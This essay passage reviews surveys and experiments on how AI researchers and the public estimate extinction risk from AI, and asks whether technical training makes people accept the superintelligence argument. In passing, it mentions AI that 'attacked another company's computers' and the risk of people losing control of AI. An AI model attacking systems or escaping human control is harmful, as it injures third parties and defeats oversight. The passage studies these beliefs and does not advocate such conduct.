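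The largest series of such surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 results, from people who had published at leading AI venues. Over half, according to Alexander, saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72% wanted safety research to be a higher priority.

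The 2023 survey, which used very similar questions, shows how much such answers depend on wording. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues randomly gave each of 2,778 researchers one of three versions of the extinction question. The median answer was 5% for extinction caused by AI advances in general, 5% for extinction within a hundred years, and 10% for extinction caused by people's inability to control AI. The last figure shouldn't be higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Naming a cause seems to have made extinction easier to believe, as in the conjunction fallacy. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

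Wording affected the dates far more. The researchers' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but didn't give them an even chance of being able to take over every occupation until 2116. An occupation is little more than a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The form of the question also mattered. Respondents asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task gave answers that averaged 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years. Most of these people evidently didn't have a worked-out forecast in mind.

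Grace's team also asked about the self-improvement argument, which they framed as the claim that once AI does nearly all research, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. The median respondent saw roughly an even chance that this was broadly correct. But the median respondent gave only a 20% chance that progress would speed up dramatically within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession by then. These answers don't strictly conflict, because the argument allows up to five years and concerns only what "could" happen. Still, a typical researcher seems able to find the argument fairly convincing without expecting an intelligence explosion.

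Only about 15% of the people contacted took part. If everyone who ignored the invitation would have answered below 10%, the share of all researchers answering 10% or more would fall to between 6% and 8%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to think the truth is far less extreme. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. The median answer among researchers who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines was 5%, the same as for the whole group.

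This last result is a problem for Cegłowski. If the argument trapped clever people who followed it closely, researchers who had barely thought about the subject should have been less worried than the rest. But people may say 5% when they mean "unlikely, though I wouldn't rule it out", in which case the figure is weak evidence about who has been persuaded.

### What they say when asked what worries them

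O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking for these probabilities because they think it treats researchers as having special insight into the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. In the summer of 2024, they instead asked researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 who wrote an answer, about 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control. The most common answer was malicious use (11%), followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, adds that the 3% was consistent between universities and industry.

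Each team has criticised the other's methods. AI Impacts puts the response rate of O'Donovan's survey at 4%, while O'Donovan's team puts it at 7.6%. Both figures are defensible, because the team emailed 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 started the survey and 4,260 gave usable answers. At either rate, people who like answering questions about AI's effects on society may be overrepresented.

The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about fake videos, which already exist. A committed believer would find that odd, since a 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and nobody expects misinformation to kill that many. Many researchers therefore either don't mean their 5% literally or don't choose their worries by multiplying deaths by probabilities. They haven't reached the conclusion Cegłowski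 feared, that no other problem is worth working on.

Few researchers worried most about existential risk or alignment, even among those who expected AGI. About half of O'Donovan's respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 5% of them named one of these risks as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

All these answers date from 2024 or earlier, before AI led a quarter of Anthropic's research or attacked another company's computers. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from July 2026, employees of AI companies warned of a "real risk" that AI's abilities would outrun people's capacity to understand or control them. However, because signing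 was voluntary, the letter doesn't show how many of their colleagues disagree.

### The public is worried too

Fear of extinction by AI isn't limited to people with a technical education. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults. Of those surveyed, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that people would lose control of it. The median AI researcher put the chance of extinction at 5% or 10%, which few people would call likely.

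The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, and people who answer polls sometimes agree with an alarming statement they have never thought about. But if it were mainly technically trained people who had this fear, researchers should be more worried than everyone else, and the polls suggest they are less worried. Other comparisons show the same pattern. Only 9% of the researchers in O'Donovan's survey thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an official survey a year earlier.

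AI scientists are more likely than the public to see both high risks and high benefits in AI, a view that fits the superintelligence narrative. In a study summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, Luye Bao and colleagues compared 2,352 AI scientists with ordinary Americans and found that 41% of the scientists held this view, against 21% of the public. The scientists were also much less likely to be sceptical of AI altogether. People who know AI well may find it easier to believe that it will be enormously powerful, for good or harm. But Bao's team asked about AI's effects on society in general, and most people who expect large effects don't expect an intelligence explosion.

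The public also agrees with many researchers about the pace of AI development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Many have reasons unrelated to superintelligence. A truck driver in rural Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was a convoy of self-driving lorries doing his job on the motorway day and night.

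Ordinary people may have got the idea from films or headlines, without reading Bostrom's argument. The polls count against the claim that the fear is limited to clever people, but they can't show whether the argument is more persuasive to engineers than to truck drivers.

### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries

Critics such as Lennard object that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes how this complaint grew into a dispute between two camps. People who worked on bias and inequality thought the other side was taking money, recruits and regulators' time. People who feared losing control of AI replied that dealing only with present harms might achieve little if a much larger disaster was coming. The paper argues that the two sides have more in common than the stereotypes suggest, because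 both distrust the companies and want AI developed responsibly.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the complaint in "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms" (2025). In three experiments with a total of 10,800 people, they showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. In every case, participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms.

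This is good evidence that worrying about one danger of AI doesn't make people worry less about another, at least in the short term. But newspapers have limited space, and parliaments have limited time for debate. Hoes and Gilardi measured what readers felt, not what editors printed, donors funded or ministers did, so the complaint about money and regulators' time remains untested.

### Knowing the argument and believing it

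*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closest to measuring exposure. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience to ask how well they knew various terms, and 111 responded. The terms included instrumental convergence, the technical name for Bostrom's idea that survival and resources help with almost any goal. Only 21% said they knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

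Those who knew such terms were more worried. Of the people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it.

Causation could also run the other way, since researchers who find the danger plausible will naturally read about it and pick up its vocabulary. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety, so some respondents had already chosen to work on the subject. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was also fairly weak, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

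The result on general technical knowledge goes against Cegłowski. The most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts than the others. In this small sample, people working in industry were the most inclined to think catastrophic risks are overstated, scoring 3.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. This may be because they understood the technology better or because they preferred not to think badly of their own work.

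### What happens when experts read the case

Field also gave each participant one of four texts at random. Three were warnings about technology: an essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on AI's goals, an older piece by the programmer Bill Joy, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI. The fourth was an ordinary magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

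Some participants used their training to resist the argument. One complained that a text extrapolated naively from a graph. This participant wrote that, by the same reasoning, Moore's law would eventually give us transistors smaller than the Planck length, a distance so small that the known laws of physics stop working. A reader without a scientific education would probably not have thought of that objection.

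For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Collin Burns showed a selection of introductions to AI safety to 28 authors randomly selected from leading machine learning conferences. They preferred technical pieces by other machine learning researchers to philosophical ones. Their favourite was a series by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Carlsmith's six-premise case for danger ranked near the bottom, though it looks like the kind of chain of reasoning that is supposed to persuade technically trained readers.

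Gates's result counts against the theory that engineers are drawn to long deductive arguments, though 28 people are too few to settle it. Machine learning is also unusually experimental for a branch of engineering. Its researchers often find that plausible ideas don't work, which may make them more like Alexander's cautious doctors than like programmers who trust any argument with no visible error. Gates also asked which texts people liked and found compelling, which may miss readers who disliked an essay but were still disturbed by it.

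The Forecasting Research Institute tried much harder to change people's minds in its eight-week collaboration between worried and sceptical participants. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among the worried and rose from 0.1% to 0.12% among the sceptics. The participants also looked for questions whose answers would bring their estimates closer. One of the best they found for the years before 2030 was expected to narrow the gap of about twenty percentage points by only about one.

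The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, so they were clever and used to changing their minds, and by the end they were unusually well informed about the argument. It still didn't persuade them, and the worried participants were equally unpersuaded by the case against it. The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the worried group 40%. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to have been about speed, which two months of argument could do little to resolve.

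### What education does to bias

Clever people on both sides are very sure of themselves, possibly because they notice bias in others more readily than in themselves. In "Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot" (2012), Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich described well-known reasoning errors to students and asked how likely they and other people were to make them. Students generally thought others were more prone to the errors. This blind spot was no smaller among students who scored higher on tests of ability, and if anything it was slightly larger.

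Cleverer people avoid some of these errors, so part of their confidence might be justified. But the researchers found that students who were free of the blind spot were no better at avoiding the errors. This applies fairly directly to the rationalist community, which has written about cognitive biases for twenty years, and equally to Pinker, who has written a book about rationality. A reader who knows all about the conjunction fallacy may feel safe from it while reading *AI 2027*. The finding gives clever people a reason to doubt their impartiality, but it doesn't predict which side they will take.

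Dan Kahan and colleagues asked whether skill with numbers can make bias worse, in "Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government" (2013). They showed 1,111 Americans the results of an invented experiment and asked whether a skin cream helped or harmed people with a rash:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The rash got better for 75% of those who used the cream and 84% of those who didn't, so the cream did harm. Many people conclude that it works because they compare the number who got better in each group, 223 and 107, instead of the proportions. Numerate people were less likely to make this mistake.

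Other participants saw the same numbers presented as crime figures from cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. These participants were more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, by about 25 percentage points among those who were poor with numbers and about 45 among those who were good with them. Kahan argues that the second group rejected the tempting wrong answer mainly when they disliked it.

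If that is right, technically trained believers and sceptics will each be good at finding mistakes in the other side's charts. Skill would then push the two sides further apart rather than make people more likely to believe in superintelligence. Hinton and LeCun, who disagree completely about the danger, are consistent with this, although two people can disagree for many other reasons. But the effect of numeracy may not be real. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. AI was also not a clear party issue in America, where Ortutay and Sanders reported in October 2026 that worry about it crossed party lines. The effect might be stronger among people who call themselves "doomers" or "accelerationists", because their view of AI has become part of their identity.

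Kimmo Eriksson's "The nonsense math effect" (2012) bears most directly on technical training. Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of two research summaries, one from anthropology and one from sociology. He added a sentence with an unrelated equation to one summary, chosen at random. About six in ten graduates in the humanities and social sciences preferred the summary with the equation. Slightly under half of graduates in mathematics, science and technology did, which is about what one would expect if the equation made no difference to them.

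Technical training seems to have protected these readers from being impressed by irrelevant mathematics. The formulas in a superintelligence forecast may therefore persuade journalists more than engineers. titotal, who found the flaw in the model behind *AI 2027*, is a physicist. But Eriksson's equation was irrelevant, which people who use equations every day could easily see. He didn't test whether they are as hard to impress with relevant, correct mathematics built on a doubtful assumption, as in *AI 2027*.

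### The experiment that nobody has published

No published study appears to have directly tested whether technical training makes people more likely to accept the argument for superintelligence. In 2024, AI Impacts ran an informal survey that presented 500 people with an argument that AI is risky. A proper test would also have to compare readers with and without technical training.

An experiment could recruit engineers and lawyers of similar age and general ability, none of whom could explain a term such as instrumental convergence. The experimenters would pay everyone to read an assigned text, so that the readers wouldn't be only those already interested in the subject. Half of each profession, chosen at random, would read the case for superintelligence as a numbered list of premises, and the other half would read something unrelated. Everyone would estimate the chance of superintelligence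 by 2035 and, separately, the chance that it would cause extinction. They would give these estimates before reading, straight afterwards and a month later, to show whether any change in belief lasted.

If Cegłowski is right, the numbered premises should persuade engineers more than lawyers. Adding a third group that reads the same case as a story would show whether the numbered form is responsible. If both versions persuaded engineers more than lawyers, the form would not explain the difference. Engineers might be more persuaded because they know more about what computers can do.

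The experiment would have to be large. If the argument moves engineers' views further than lawyers' by a fifth of a standard deviation, a small but meaningful difference, the experimenters would need about 780 people in each of the four basic groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is about 3,100 people in all, compared with Field's 87.

A difference between the professions still wouldn't show which of them was reasoning badly, since the engineers might be right to change their views more. To find out, the experimenters could add equally persuasive cases for old, obscure technological forecasts, half of which came true. If engineers accepted 40% of the true forecasts and 10% of the false ones, they would be four times as likely to be convinced by a true forecast as by a false one, and would have good reason to trust the feeling of being convinced. If they accepted 40% of both,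 being convinced would be no evidence that a forecast was true, and they would do better to follow Alexander's policy of learned helplessness. Repeating the calculation for lawyers would show whether technical training makes people better at judging such arguments or only more willing to accept them.

After the publicity of autumn 2026, the hardest part might be finding 1,500 engineers who hadn't already heard the argument.
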